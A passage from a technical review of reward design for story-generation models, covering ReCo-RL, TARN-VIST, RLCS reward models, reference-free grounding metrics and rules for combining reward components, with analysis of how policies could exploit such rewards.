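where y* is the human-written sentence, y a sampled one, and b the baseline, the average reward of the sentences sampled for that photo. The second term is the policy-gradient step written as a loss. Both losses have the same step size. The likelihood term keeps the policy close to human wording, much as it restored readability in the mixed objective for news summaries.

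Each sentence is credited only with its own reward. If nothing can naturally follow the second sentence of a story, the low coherence score reduces the third sentence's reward but not the second's. Training therefore does little to make the policy prepare for later sentences, which is a large part of telling a story. Hu and colleagues do not explain how they score the first sentence, although the coherence and expressiveness formulas both need a preceding sentence.

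### Results on the overlap metrics

Hu and colleagues compared their three versions with AREL and with HSRL, a 2019 storytelling model trained with a constraint on topic consistency. SPICE, a metric from image captioning, compares the content of two texts more than their exact wording.

| System | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCo-RL | 12.4 | 33.9 | 29.9 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
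| BLEU-trained | 14.4 | 35.2 | 30.1 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 14.3 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| AREL | 13.6 | 35.2 | 29.3 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| HSRL | 9.8 | 30.1 | 25.1 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

ReCo-RL scored below the BLEU-trained version on METEOR, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4, matched it on SPICE and beat it only on CIDEr. The entity weights should raise CIDEr scores, because CIDEr gives more credit for rare phrases and the names of particular things are rarer than stock phrases like "we had a great time".

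AREL scores higher than ReCo-RL on every metric in the table except ROUGE-L, although the paper's abstract presents ReCo-RL as better than state-of-the-art baselines on traditional metrics. ReCo-RL's lower scores are not evidence that its stories are worse, since human-written VIST stories score even lower on METEOR.

### Results on the reward's own scores

Hu and colleagues also averaged each component over the test stories and multiplied the result by 100. A system trained on these scores should do best on them, so its leads mainly confirm that the optimisation worked.

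| System | Relevance | Coherence | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCo-RL | 10.39 | 12.74 | 39.37 |
| BLEU-trained | 2.17 | 12.40 | 30.41 |
| Maximum likelihood | 5.46 | 7.92 | 30.76 |
| AREL | 3.27 | 9.90 | 34.98 |
| HSRL | 1.95 | 7.21 | 33.27 |

Surprisingly, BLEU training raised the coherence score from 7.92 to 12.40, although its reward had no coherence component. ReCo-RL, whose reward had one, reached only 12.74. The stories produced by BLEU training likely scored well because they were vague and stayed on one subject, and the predictor used to score coherence was trained to detect changes of topic.

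BLEU training instead lowered relevance from 5.46 to 2.17. Relevance is a form of BLEU, so the drop is hard to explain unless the entity weights have a large effect or the calculation differs in some other way. The model may have learned to use common phrases that match somewhere in a reference story instead of describing the particular things in each photo.

The printed formulas cannot have produced all the figures in this table. The full coherence formula squeezes two numbers into the range from −1 to 1 and then converts them into probabilities, so the lowest possible result is 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12, or 12 on the table's scale. Three of the five systems average below 10. Counting every story's first sentence as zero would lower the minimum only to 9.5, which is still above the scores of HSRL and the maximum-likelihood version.

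The expressiveness figures look too low as well. In one sample ReCo-RL story about a dinner party, no two sentences share a pair of consecutive words. By the formula, every sentence should score 1 and the story 100, but the reported score is 41.71. Smoothing inside BLEU could explain part of the difference, though Hu and colleagues mention none. The scores probably didn't come from the published formula, but comparisons between systems may still be fair if every system's stories were scored the same way.

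### What the raters preferred

For the human test, Hu and colleagues took 500 stories from each system for the same photo sequences. Three crowd workers compared each ReCo-RL story with another system's story and chose the better one on relevance, coherence and expressiveness, or called a tie. In all, 862 people took part. The table gives the percentage who preferred ReCo-RL, then the percentage who preferred the other system.

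| ReCo-RL against | Relevance | Coherence | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-trained | 74.5 to 17.6 | 72.3 to 18.9 | 71.5 to 19.5 |
| Maximum likelihood | 64.1 to 27.0 | 57.7 to 34.3 | 61.0 to 30.5 |
| AREL | 62.2 to 27.6 | 58.7 to 31.3 | 58.6 to 32.4 |
| HSRL | 53.8 to 36.1 | 51.9 to 38.0 | 53.3 to 38.6 |

This is strong evidence that the composite reward beat BLEU as a training signal, because the two versions share an architecture and the raters agreed well with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.62 and 0.78 for this comparison. By contrast, the BLEU-trained version had scored higher on three of the five overlap metrics.

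The sample stories show what the raters were probably responding to. For photos of a street protest, the BLEU-trained version wrote "there were many people there" and then "we had a lot of people there", while ReCo-RL mentioned the protest, a rally, signs and flags. ReCo-RL's sentences were more specific and less repetitive, but often odd. One has people "there to get a sign in the city", and a story about a military ceremony opens with "today was a picture of the military officer".

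If the component scores measured what the raters cared about, ReCo-RL's lead on a score should be larger where its lead among raters is larger. In each cell of the next table, the first number is ReCo-RL's lead on the component score and the second is its percentage-point lead among raters.

| ReCo-RL against | Relevance | Coherence | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-trained | 8.2 / 56.9 | 0.3 / 53.4 | 9.0 / 52.0 |
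| Maximum likelihood | 4.9 / 37.1 | 4.8 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 30.5 |
| AREL | 7.1 / 34.6 | 2.8 / 27.4 | 4.4 / 26.2 |
| HSRL | 8.4 / 17.7 | 5.5 / 13.9 | 6.1 / 14.7 |

For coherence, ranking the four comparisons by ReCo-RL's lead on the score gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by how strongly raters preferred ReCo-RL. Its lead was smallest over the BLEU-trained version, where raters preferred it most, and largest over HSRL, where they preferred it least. The two rankings agree best for expressiveness, with only AREL and HSRL out of order, and relevance shows no clear pattern. Four comparisons are too few to establish a correlation, but they don't support using the coherence score to measure what readers find coherent.

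### Three judgements or one overall impression

The raters' preferences barely change from one criterion to the next. Against the BLEU-trained version, the share preferring ReCo-RL ranges only from 71.5 to 74.5 per cent. The raters may have formed one overall impression of each story and given the same answer three times. If so, the figures show a general preference, and the "Coherence" column contains little information about coherence specifically.

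Raters can tell such criteria apart. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) had three people score each of 1,056 stories on relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The stories were responses to short written prompts, and most were machine-written. Rankings of the stories on different criteria had an average agreement of 40.7 per cent on Kendall's measure, where 100 per cent means identical rankings. Agreement was lowest between relevance and the other criteria, which makes sense because an excellent story can ignore its prompt. Agreement was higher when Chhun and colleagues averaged the scores for each system before ranking. The figures for ReCo-RL are also averages over many stories, so we should expect some of their similarity even from careful raters.

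*SCO-VIST* (Wang, Han and Poon, 2024) provides a closer comparison. It presents a new storytelling system and reports a human evaluation against ReCo-RL on VIST. Raters chose between pairs of stories, answering separate questions on three similar criteria. They preferred the new system's stories 93.4 per cent of the time on coherence, 82.2 per cent on grounding in the photos and 71.6 per cent on lack of repetition. The 22-point spread shows that this format does not force raters to give similar answers across criteria. It also suggests that, relative to the new system, ReCo-RL did best on avoiding repetition and worst on coherence.

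One way to reduce the overlap is to ask about each quality in a separate task. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, this makes the ratings less correlated but costs more. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), the organisers of a 2017 competition in generating restaurant descriptions report that they collected ratings of quality and naturalness in separate tasks. They hid the input data from the people who rated naturalness. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, put all three questions on one form.

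Replacing the raters with language models does not remove the problem. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026), Li and Chaturvedi divided texts into those with similar human scores on all criteria and those with one score that differed from the rest. If a judge's score for one criterion is affected by other qualities of the text, it should agree with people less often on the second group. When Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) gave a general assessment of factual consistency in news summaries, its correlation with human scores differed between the two groups by 20.5 points. When the same model checked the summaries fact by fact, the gap was only 5.9 points and not statistically significant. Li and Chaturvedi found significant gaps in most of their tests, which included tests on the stories of Chhun and colleagues.

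The form Hu and colleagues used raises a further doubt about the coherence figures. In the copy printed in the paper's appendix, the instructions define relevance, coherence and expressiveness, but the three questions are about relevance, expressiveness and "Concreteness". The AREL study used the same three criteria as these questions, so the "Concreteness" label may be left over from an older form. If the raters saw this version, some of them may have rated concreteness instead of coherence.

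### Which component did the work

The instructions also made the rating criteria similar to the reward. Raters read that a relevant story "covers the main objects appearing in the images", which the entity weights encourage, and that an expressive story "contains no repetition", which the expressiveness formula measures. The ratings can therefore show that people noticed the intended changes, but not that the changes made the stories better overall, because raters weren't asked about overall quality. More recent studies often include that question. In *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* (2025), for example, ten people ranked stories from seven systems on relevance, coherence, engagement, style and how much they liked the story overall.

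Some evidence supports the choice of qualities. For *RoViST*, 26 people rated 80 machine-written stories on grounding, coherence and lack of repetition, and also voted for the best of four stories for each photo sequence. The correlation with the votes was 0.66 for coherence, 0.42 for grounding and 0.38 for lack of repetition. The sum of the three ratings had a higher correlation, 0.75, than any single rating. So a composite of these qualities is a reasonable target if the scores measure them well. But ReCo-RL's score for coherence, the quality that mattered most to these readers, is its least convincing.

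Hu and colleagues report no experiments that remove one component, use only one, or weight the components unequally, so their results don't show what each component contributed. Comparing ReCo-RL with their BLEU-trained version doesn't show this either, because the entire reward differs between the two. All of the improvement could have come from the entity weights and the repetition penalty, with the coherence score adding nothing.

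A later test by other researchers suggests the same. In *SCO-VIST*, Wang, Han and Poon scored stories from ReCo-RL and AREL with the RoViST metrics, which measure roughly the same three qualities as the reward but use different calculations. *VIST-GPT* (2025) describes these metrics as closer to human judgement than n-gram overlap.

| System | Grounding | Coherence | Non-redundancy | Words per story |
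|---|---|---|---|---|
| AREL | 66.2 | 57.1 | 83.4 | 44.8 |
| ReCo-RL | 67.8 | 57.3 | 91.9 | 49.3 |

ReCo-RL repeated itself much less than AREL, even though its stories were longer and had more room for repetition. It scored slightly better than AREL on grounding and about the same on coherence. Four other storytelling systems in the test scored higher than ReCo-RL on coherence, between 60.4 and 68.6. The coherence metric is imperfect and correlates with human ratings at about 0.45. The test also did not include ReCo-RL's maximum-likelihood version, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the networks.

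### Texts that would exploit the reward

Combining components should make a text that exploits one of them lose points on another. In ReCo-RL, this works well for some exploits and badly for others.

A list of nouns can score well on relevance. With the two wedding references from before and β = 1, the string "the bride the girls" matches on every word and on two of its three word pairs. Its relevance score is 0.80, almost twice the 0.43 of "the bride smiled". The policy cannot see the references when it writes, but it could learn which nouns usually go with photos of weddings. Expressiveness would lower the reward only if the list recurred in a later sentence. Coherence may not help much either, because the list is on topic and the predictor's negative examples were well-formed human sentences. The likelihood loss is probably better protection, since a person is very unlikely to write such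 a string as a sentence.

A policy could raise its coherence score by repeating itself, for example by writing "the guests were having a great time" under every photo so that the topic never changes. The expressiveness score works as intended here, because an exact copy of an earlier sentence scores zero. But the policy can avoid that penalty by rewording, since "everyone enjoyed the evening" and "it was so much fun" share no word pairs. The relevance score would then have to correct for this by giving a higher reward to sentences that name something from the references.

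Expressiveness is the easiest of the three rewards to exploit on its own, because any nonsense with fresh wording gets full marks. Under a photo of a beach, "Purple elevators negotiate quietly" scores 1 for expressiveness, but its relevance is zero because it matches nothing in a normal reference. The change of topic should lower its coherence too.

None of the components would do much to discourage a template with changing nouns. For example, "they were happy to see the bride", "we were proud of the flowers" and "everyone was excited about the girls" all name entities from the references, suit a wedding and have no word pair in common. They are also ordinary English, so the likelihood loss does little to discourage them. Some of ReCo-RL's output comes close to this pattern, with people who were "very happy to see the awards ceremony" in one story and "very proud of the flags" in another.

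Better scores on the same three qualities would not necessarily solve this. Surikuchi and colleagues measured how much machine stories differed from human ones in grounding, coherence and repetition. They then took 100 stories from each of the two systems closest to humans and had people compare them with human stories for the same photos. For one system, people preferred the human story in 46 per cent of cases and the machine's in 17 per cent. For the other, the figures were 57 and 6 per cent. People marked down stories that described one event after another with no overall narrative, even when the sentences fitted together and matched the photos, and they generally preferred stories that expressed emotion.

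## Later reward designs for story generation

The three scores in ReCo-RL's reward each apply to a single sentence, either alone or together with the sentences before it. Later designs score the topic of the whole story, the identity of its characters from photo to photo, or its overall quality compared with another story's. They also depend more on large pretrained models, which were used first in the reward and later to write the stories. Of the three designs described here, only the most recent, a reward model trained on screenwriters' choices, has evidence from readers that the reward itself improved the stories.

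### Rewarding agreement on topic

*TARN-VIST* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) rewards stories for staying on the topic of their photos. Its story generator, trained on VIST, is still a pair of small recurrent networks almost identical to ReCo-RL's. The method uses pretrained language models only to compute the reward, which compares three topics, each a word or short phrase.

- **Photo topic.** An image-recognition service names the three likeliest concepts in each photo, and the system drops general ones such as "people". It puts each remaining concept into the sentence "The topic of this photo is …". CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then picks the sentence closest to the average of the five photos.
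- **Reference topic.** A keyword extractor called RAKE takes a phrase from the human-written story.
- **Generated topic.** RAKE does the same for the policy's story.

The reward is

r = 0.5 · BLEU + 0.5 · sim(generated, photo) + 0.5 · sim(generated, reference),

where sim is the cosine similarity between BERT's vectors for the two phrases. As in ReCo-RL, training combines this reward with the maximum-likelihood loss in equal parts.

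For one set of beach photos, the photo topic was "Seashore" and the reference topic was "Good Day". "Seashore" favours a story about these particular photos, while "Good Day" favours the kind of stock phrase that Hu and colleagues had tried to get rid of.

Chen and colleagues took ReCo-RL's published scores as a baseline and added the reward terms in turn.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
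|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCo-RL baseline | 12.40 | 33.90 | 8.60 | 8.30 |
| BLEU | 12.82 | 35.36 | 11.58 | 10.84 |
| BLEU, photo topic | 13.10 | 35.62 | 11.70 | 11.37 |
| BLEU, reference topic | 13.44 | 35.80 | 10.99 | 11.36 |
| All three | 13.46 | 35.88 | 12.07 | 11.25 |

Most of the improvement came before the reward included either topic term. CIDEr rose by 2.98 in the first step and by only 0.49 when both topic terms were added. BLEU probably doesn't explain the first gain either, because Hu and colleagues trained nearly the same networks on BLEU and got a CIDEr of 6.7. The two BLEU-trained versions differ by almost five points, which suggests a difference in the training set-up or the scoring software. That gap is about ten times the gain from the topic terms.

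Chen and colleagues chose equal topic weights after a small search. They fixed BLEU's weight at 0.5 and tried six ways of dividing a total of 1 between the two topics. CIDEr ranged from 11.23 to 12.07, and the equal split scored best on every metric. Its scores almost exactly match the final system's, so the researchers apparently chose the weights on the same stories they used for the final comparison.

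Twenty volunteers compared 100 of TARN-VIST's stories with those of two older systems, KE-VIST and PR-VIST. They preferred TARN-VIST to KE-VIST by 67 to 19 per cent on relevance and 50 to 22 per cent on coherence, and to PR-VIST by 60 to 30 per cent on relevance and 62 to 18 per cent on coherence. Both older systems plan a story in stages, with networks quite different from TARN-VIST's. The volunteers saw no stories from a version of TARN-VIST without the topic terms in its reward, so their votes don't show whether rewarding topic helped.

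### Recognising the same character across photos

A story written from photos can stay on topic but treat one woman who appears in three of them as three different women. Oliveira and Martins de Matos (2025), in *Entity Re-identification in Visual Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward to discourage this error. Their vision-language model, Qwen Storyteller, has 7 billion parameters and had already been trained on 4,178 stories about film frames. Before each story, it writes tables that give every character and object an identifier, such as "char1", and the coordinates of a box around it in each frame where it appears. It then uses these identifiers to tag mentions of the characters and objects in the story.

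The contrast in the title is between real sequences and 4,178 mixed-up ones, which combine frames from different stories. Linking characters across frames raises the reward for a real sequence and lowers it for a mixed-up one. An output with a broken format gets −1. Any other output gets

r = 0.5 · R_link + 0.5 · R_tag.

For a real sequence, R_link = 0.6 · C + 0.4 · O, where C is the share of frames in which a listed character appears, averaged over characters, and O is the same for objects. For a mixed-up sequence, R_link is 1 minus that sum. R_tag is the share of pronouns and proper names that are tagged, with characters and objects weighted equally.

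If the tables for five frames list a woman in four and a man in two, C is (4 + 2)/(2 × 5) = 0.6. If O is 0.3, R_link is then 0.48 for a real sequence and 0.52 for a mixed-up one.

The policy could raise C to 0.8 by leaving the man out of the table, or raise it by listing the woman in all five frames. The format check requires each box to lie inside its image, but nothing checks who is in the box. Oliveira and Martins de Matos chose fixed rules because policies often exploit neural reward models, but a policy can also exploit a rule that counts the model's own entries. The mixed-up sequences only partly prevent this, because doing well on them requires detecting that the frames come from different films, which is easier than telling apart two similar men in one film.

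Training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which replaces the sampling and scoring of policy-gradient training with a fixed set of pairs. The starting model wrote several outputs for each sequence, and the reward ranked them. From these came one pair per sequence, a better output y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, with rewards at least 0.05 apart. DPO then minimises

L = −log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺)/p_start(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p_start(y⁻) ] ),

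where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β was 0.1. The loss falls as the better output gains probability relative to the worse one, measured from the starting model. Within a pair only the order counts, so a gap of 0.05 has the same force as a gap of 1.

The table compares the starting model with the largest of three versions trained with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains an added set. Precision is the share of the model's entity references that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct references that the model makes.

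| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, characters | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Precision, objects | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Precision, all | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Recall, characters | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Recall, objects | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Recall, all | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| F1 (precision and recall combined) | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Mean average precision | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
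| Characters in five or more frames | 37.7% | 49.3% |
| Objects in five or more frames | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Well-formed outputs | 79.1% | 97.5% |

The clearest gains are in what the reward counts directly. Almost all outputs now have the right format, and the share of "his" with a tag rose from 45.9 to 87.1 per cent. The model also makes more references, and more of them are wrong, especially for objects. The gain in F1 is doubtful, because F1 calculated from the overall precision and recall falls from 0.47 to 0.46 after training. The reported F1 figures are presumably averages over stories.

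The contrast between real and mixed-up sequences seems to have failed. R_link rose from 0.34 to 0.39 on real sequences, as intended, but fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on mixed-up ones, where it is 1 minus the amount of linking. Linking therefore increased by 0.05 in both cases, so the model learned to link more everywhere. Oliveira and Martins de Matos suggest more training on mixed-up sequences, but they still conclude that the method teaches models when not to make connections. All their measures are automatic, and no readers judged the stories.

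### Measuring visual stories without references

Measures that need no human-written reference could have tested such a system more directly. The best known for visual stories are RoViST and GROOViST. RoViST, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, scores coherence by the order of neighbouring sentences and non-redundancy by how much wording repeats. For grounding, a trained network compares each noun with 50 regions of the five photos and keeps the best similarity. The score is

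log Σ exp( rarity of the noun · best similarity ),

summed over all nouns in the story. Every term in the sum is positive, so an extra noun raises the score even if no photo shows the thing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a story with many non-visual nouns could outscore a better grounded one.

Surikuchi, Pezzelle and Fernández (2023), in *GROOViST*, found that this flaw matters in practice. They paired each VIST photo sequence with the best of five random stories written for other photos, and RoViST's grounding score was higher on average for these wrong pairs than for the right ones. Choosing the best of five favours the wrong pairs, but two other metrics still scored the right pairs higher on average.

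One of those was their own metric, GROOViST. For each noun phrase in the story, it uses CLIP to find the best-matching region in any photo, then subtracts the average match score across the dataset, so a badly matched phrase counts against the story. It multiplies each result by a rating of how concrete the words are, so that "time" matters less than "cake", and averages over the phrases. The metric ignores verbs, so "the man caught the ball" and "the man dropped the ball" score the same.

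A higher grounding score doesn't necessarily mean a better story. In one example from Surikuchi and colleagues in 2024, the general-purpose model BLIP-2 produced little more than captions for photos of a barbecue. It scored 1.02 on grounding, above the human story's 0.93, but only 0.29 on coherence, where the human story scored 0.99. Their measure of distance from the human story therefore counts a score that is too high as well as one that is too low:

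d = ( |difference in grounding| + |difference in coherence| + |difference in repetition| ) / 3.

LLaVA, a general vision-language model with no training on VIST, had an average distance of 0.16, compared with 0.214 for a specialised model one fiftieth of its size.

*VIST-GPT* reports much smaller distances. This system fine-tunes a compact pretrained language model on VIST by maximum likelihood, without a reward. These are its scores on 900 test examples, next to those of AREL and MCSM+BART, a 2021 system that plans with commonsense concepts.

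| System | Grounding (GROOViST) | Coherence (RoViST) | Non-redundancy (RoViST) | Distance from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AREL | 0.600 | 0.569 | 0.833 | 0.240 |
| MCSM+BART | 0.865 | 0.665 | 0.900 | 0.098 |
| VIST-GPT | 0.996 | 0.784 | 0.930 | 0.046 |

The distances in this table are not comparable with LLaVA's 0.16. Average human scores of 0.934, 0.838 and 0.951 exactly reproduce the distances of all six systems in the paper, which means the calculation averaged the scores before taking the differences, so too much grounding in one story cancels out too little in another. VIST-GPT's grounding score of 0.996 is the highest, but it is also above the human level by these averages, so it departs from human writing. The comparison with older systems uses only automatic scores.

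Still, a model trained without a reward scored well above AREL, whose policy had a learned reward but no pretrained language model. *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* also avoids reinforcement learning and describes unstable training as a continuing problem for custom rewards on VIST. *MMCOMET* focuses on the story generator and its background knowledge. Replacing an older generator with LLaVA raised the overall RoViST score from 77.7 to 82.2, and adding a commonsense knowledge graph that includes images raised it to 83.5.

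### A reward model that writes an analysis first

For text-only stories, large models now both generate the text and supply the reward. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a method they call RLCS to train a 72-billion-parameter model to continue a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part. Before the reward training, they trained the model on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels.

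The reward comes from a second model, with 32 billion parameters, that compares two continuations of the same story. It writes an analysis of their coherence, originality, emotional effect, and consistency with the outline and characters, then picks the better one based on that analysis. Because no fixed weights combine these dimensions, pacing can decide one comparison and dialogue the next, and a designer cannot adjust the balance by changing a number.

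Li and colleagues trained this reward model in two stages.

1. **Imitation.** Professional screenwriters had picked the better story in more than 4,000 pairs, without giving reasons. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the missing analyses and judged every pair in both orders. The reward model learned to imitate the roughly 1,400 cases in which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's.
2. **Reinforcement.** The other human-labelled pairs went into GRPO training, together with pairs on which several commercial models agreed. The reward model got +1 for picking the labelled story and −1 for picking the other. The analysis earned nothing of its own at this stage.

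They then tested it on 500 new pairs that screenwriters had judged.

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Reward model that outputs only a number | 54.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.0% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 62.0% |
| RLCS reward model, first stage only | 63.1% |
| RLCS reward model, both stages | 68.3% |

With 500 pairs, the last figure has a margin of error of about four points. The paper describes this figure as agreement with human judgements of creativity, but the screenwriters chose the better story overall, for reasons that included coherence and consistent characters.

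*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) takes its reward directly from a language model's feedback, using criteria based on the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's theory of narrative. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained this way beat supervised fine-tuning at counterfactual storytelling. They improved on criteria that the reward promotes, such as logic and completeness, though high scores also agreed with a blind sample of human preferences. The paper concludes that Todorov's theory is too narrow because it covers features of the text but not the reader's part in making a story.

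### What 68 per cent agreement implies

Random guessing would match the screenwriters half the time, so 68 per cent is a little over a third of the way from guessing to full agreement. How good that is depends on how often two screenwriters would agree. The reward model would be close to a human judge if they agreed on 75 per cent of pairs, but far off if they agreed on 95 per cent.

In RLCS, the policy writes a group of stories for each prompt, and the system picks one at random for comparison. Each of the others gets +1 if the reward model prefers it to that story and −1 if not. If the reward model is right 68.3 per cent of the time, the better story of a pair earns 0.683 − 0.317 = 0.37 on average, compared with 1 under a perfect reward model. The training signal is weaker because nearly a third of the comparisons give a reward with the wrong sign.

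If the mistakes are random, they mostly make training slower. If each of 25 independent comparisons has a 68 per cent chance of being right, the majority verdict will be right about 97 per cent of the time, and training averages over far more than 25 comparisons.

Consistent mistakes do not average out. A judge might always prefer a story that ends with a moral, even though such endings have nothing to do with quality. If exactly one story has a moral in half the pairs, the judge is right in half of those by chance. If it is right in 86 per cent of the other pairs, its overall agreement is again 68 per cent. A policy trained against this judge would soon end every story with a moral, after which the preference would have no further effect because the stories would no longer differ in this way. If the judge instead preferred something that can keep increasing, such as length or the density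 of metaphors, the policy could keep exploiting that preference.

Either kind of judge could score 68 per cent. Some of the RLCS reward model's mistakes are probably consistent, since part of its training data came from agreement among commercial models. Requiring agreement removes their random errors but keeps any preferences they share. The reward model may also be less accurate on the comparisons that occur in training. Li and colleagues built the test pairs to differ in qualities such as pacing and dialogue, whereas two stories by the same policy for the same prompt are likely to be more alike and harder to rank.

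Two features of RLCS should limit the harm. Training keeps a likelihood loss on the novel excerpts alongside the reward. Each reward also depends on the policy's confidence in its wording. A winning story receives half the usual reward if that confidence was high and one and a half times the usual reward if it was low, which reduces the incentive to settle on one formula.

Human annotators compared the resulting stories with others on 300 new prompts.

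| RLCS against | Prefer RLCS | Tie | Prefer the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reward training | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard training with the number-only reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Li and colleagues also tested a version of RLCS that kept the confidence weighting but used the number-only reward model. Annotators preferred full RLCS to this version 62.7 per cent of the time, and to a version without the confidence weighting 58.9 per cent of the time. An imperfect reward model therefore gave the policy useful guidance until training ended. These comparisons used finished models, so they don't show whether readers' preference was still rising by then or had already begun to fall.

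## Combining scores into one reward

The formula that combines a reward's components determines which faults a text can offset with other strengths. A weighted sum lets a text offset any fault. A product makes this harder, and a gate prevents it for the gated component. Some systems don't combine the scores and instead use a different score for each prompt.

This example uses invented scores from 0 to 1 for the relevance (r1 in the table) and expressiveness (r2) of three stories about the same photos. Story A names everything in the photos but repeats the same stock phrase, and scores 1.0 for relevance and 0.1 for expressiveness. Story B does moderately well on both, scoring 0.5 for each. Story C has fresh wording but little to do with the photos, and scores 0.1 for relevance and 1.0 for expressiveness.

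| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5·r1 + 0.5·r2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Product | r1·r2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | √(r1·r2) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gate | r1 if r2 ≥ 0.4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Random draw | r1 or r2, with equal chances | 1.0 or 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 or 1.0 |

### The Pareto frontier

A text is on the Pareto frontier if no other available text scores at least as well on every component and better on at least one. Stories A, B and C are all on the frontier, but a fourth story with 0.4 on both scores would not be, because B beats it on both. Along the frontier, a higher score on one component always comes with a lower score on another, so a combination rule has to favour some frontier texts over others.

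No weighted sum ranks B first. If relevance has weight w and expressiveness has weight 1 − w, the totals are 0.1 + 0.9w for A, 0.5 for B and 1 − 0.9w for C. A beats B when w is above 0.444, and C beats B when w is below 0.556. Together, these ranges cover every possible w.

On a graph of the two scores, texts with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and B lies below the line from A to C. If B scored 0.6 on both components, it would lie above that line, and any w between 0.444 and 0.556 would rank it first. Whether a weighted sum can rank a balanced text first therefore depends on what else the policy can write, which the designer rarely knows in advance.

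Average scores can hide the problem. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.55 on both components, so a table of averages would rank it above a policy that always writes B, even though the mixed policy never writes a balanced text. The difference shows up only in the scores of individual texts. Multiplying the two scores of each text and then averaging the products gives 0.10 for the mixed policy and 0.25 for the one that always writes B.

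The KL penalty makes such mixtures likely, because it keeps some probability on every text the starting model could write. If the three stories start out equally probable and β is 0.1, the best policy under the equal-weight sum writes A and C each 38 per cent of the time and B 23 per cent. Under the product, it writes B 69 per cent of the time.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum trades its components against each other at a fixed rate. With weights of 2 and 1, a gain of 0.1 on the first component offsets a loss of 0.2 on the second, even if the second score is already close to zero. A text can therefore lack one quality entirely and still score highest. ReCo-RL's three-part reward was a weighted sum.

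Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, showed how much changing a single weight can affect the text. They trained a language model to answer factual questions from supplied passages. Crowd workers marked the errors in its answers, and the researchers trained three reward models on these marks. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, the factuality model does the same for each sentence, and the completeness model scores the entire answer. The researchers varied only the relevance weight, keeping factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of the text in which the reward models found no error.

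| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

The factuality score rose by ten points although its weight didn't change. Because the model was penalized less for straying from the question, it took more of its answer from the passages, which made the answer longer, more complete and more accurate. These scores come from the reward models used in training, but Wu and colleagues also read 30 examples and found the same pattern in 24. They present it as an advantage, since some users want a short answer and others want the background.

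Removing a component altogether had more extreme effects. Without the relevance reward, the average length rose from 102 to 179 and the completeness score from 0.27 to 0.74, because the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, relevance rose from 0.52 to 0.72, but the model answered without using the passages and made up facts. Each of these two rewards kept the model from exploiting the others, which is a good argument for combining them.

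In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found similar trade-offs in a system that writes search advertisements for the Chinese company Baidu. They first defined the task as maximising the conversion rate (roughly, how often showing an ad leads to a click and then a sale or sign-up) while keeping quality and diversity above set minimums. For training, they replaced this with a single reward that combines all three, so a text could make up for falling short on quality or diversity with a higher conversion rate.

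The conversion score in this reward is another model's prediction. The structure score covers length and format, and the semantic quality score covers correctness, relevance and compliance with advertising rules. The diversity score penalises phrases of two to ten words that recur across the ads. Wang and colleagues added the rewards one at a time and recorded the scores after 150 training steps.

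| Rewards in training | Structure | Predicted conversion (%) | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 0.937 | 0.128 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversion added | 0.834 | 0.450 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.824 | 0.320 | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Semantic quality added | 0.812 | 0.184 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

The conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversion, but diversity fell by more than half and semantic quality by a quarter. Adding a diversity reward restored diversity but not semantic quality, which makes sense because an ad can be both unusual and wrong. Semantic quality recovered only once it had its own reward, and by then predicted conversion had fallen to 0.184. Longer training might have reversed some of that drop, since Wang and colleagues describe conversion as improving more slowly with each added reward.

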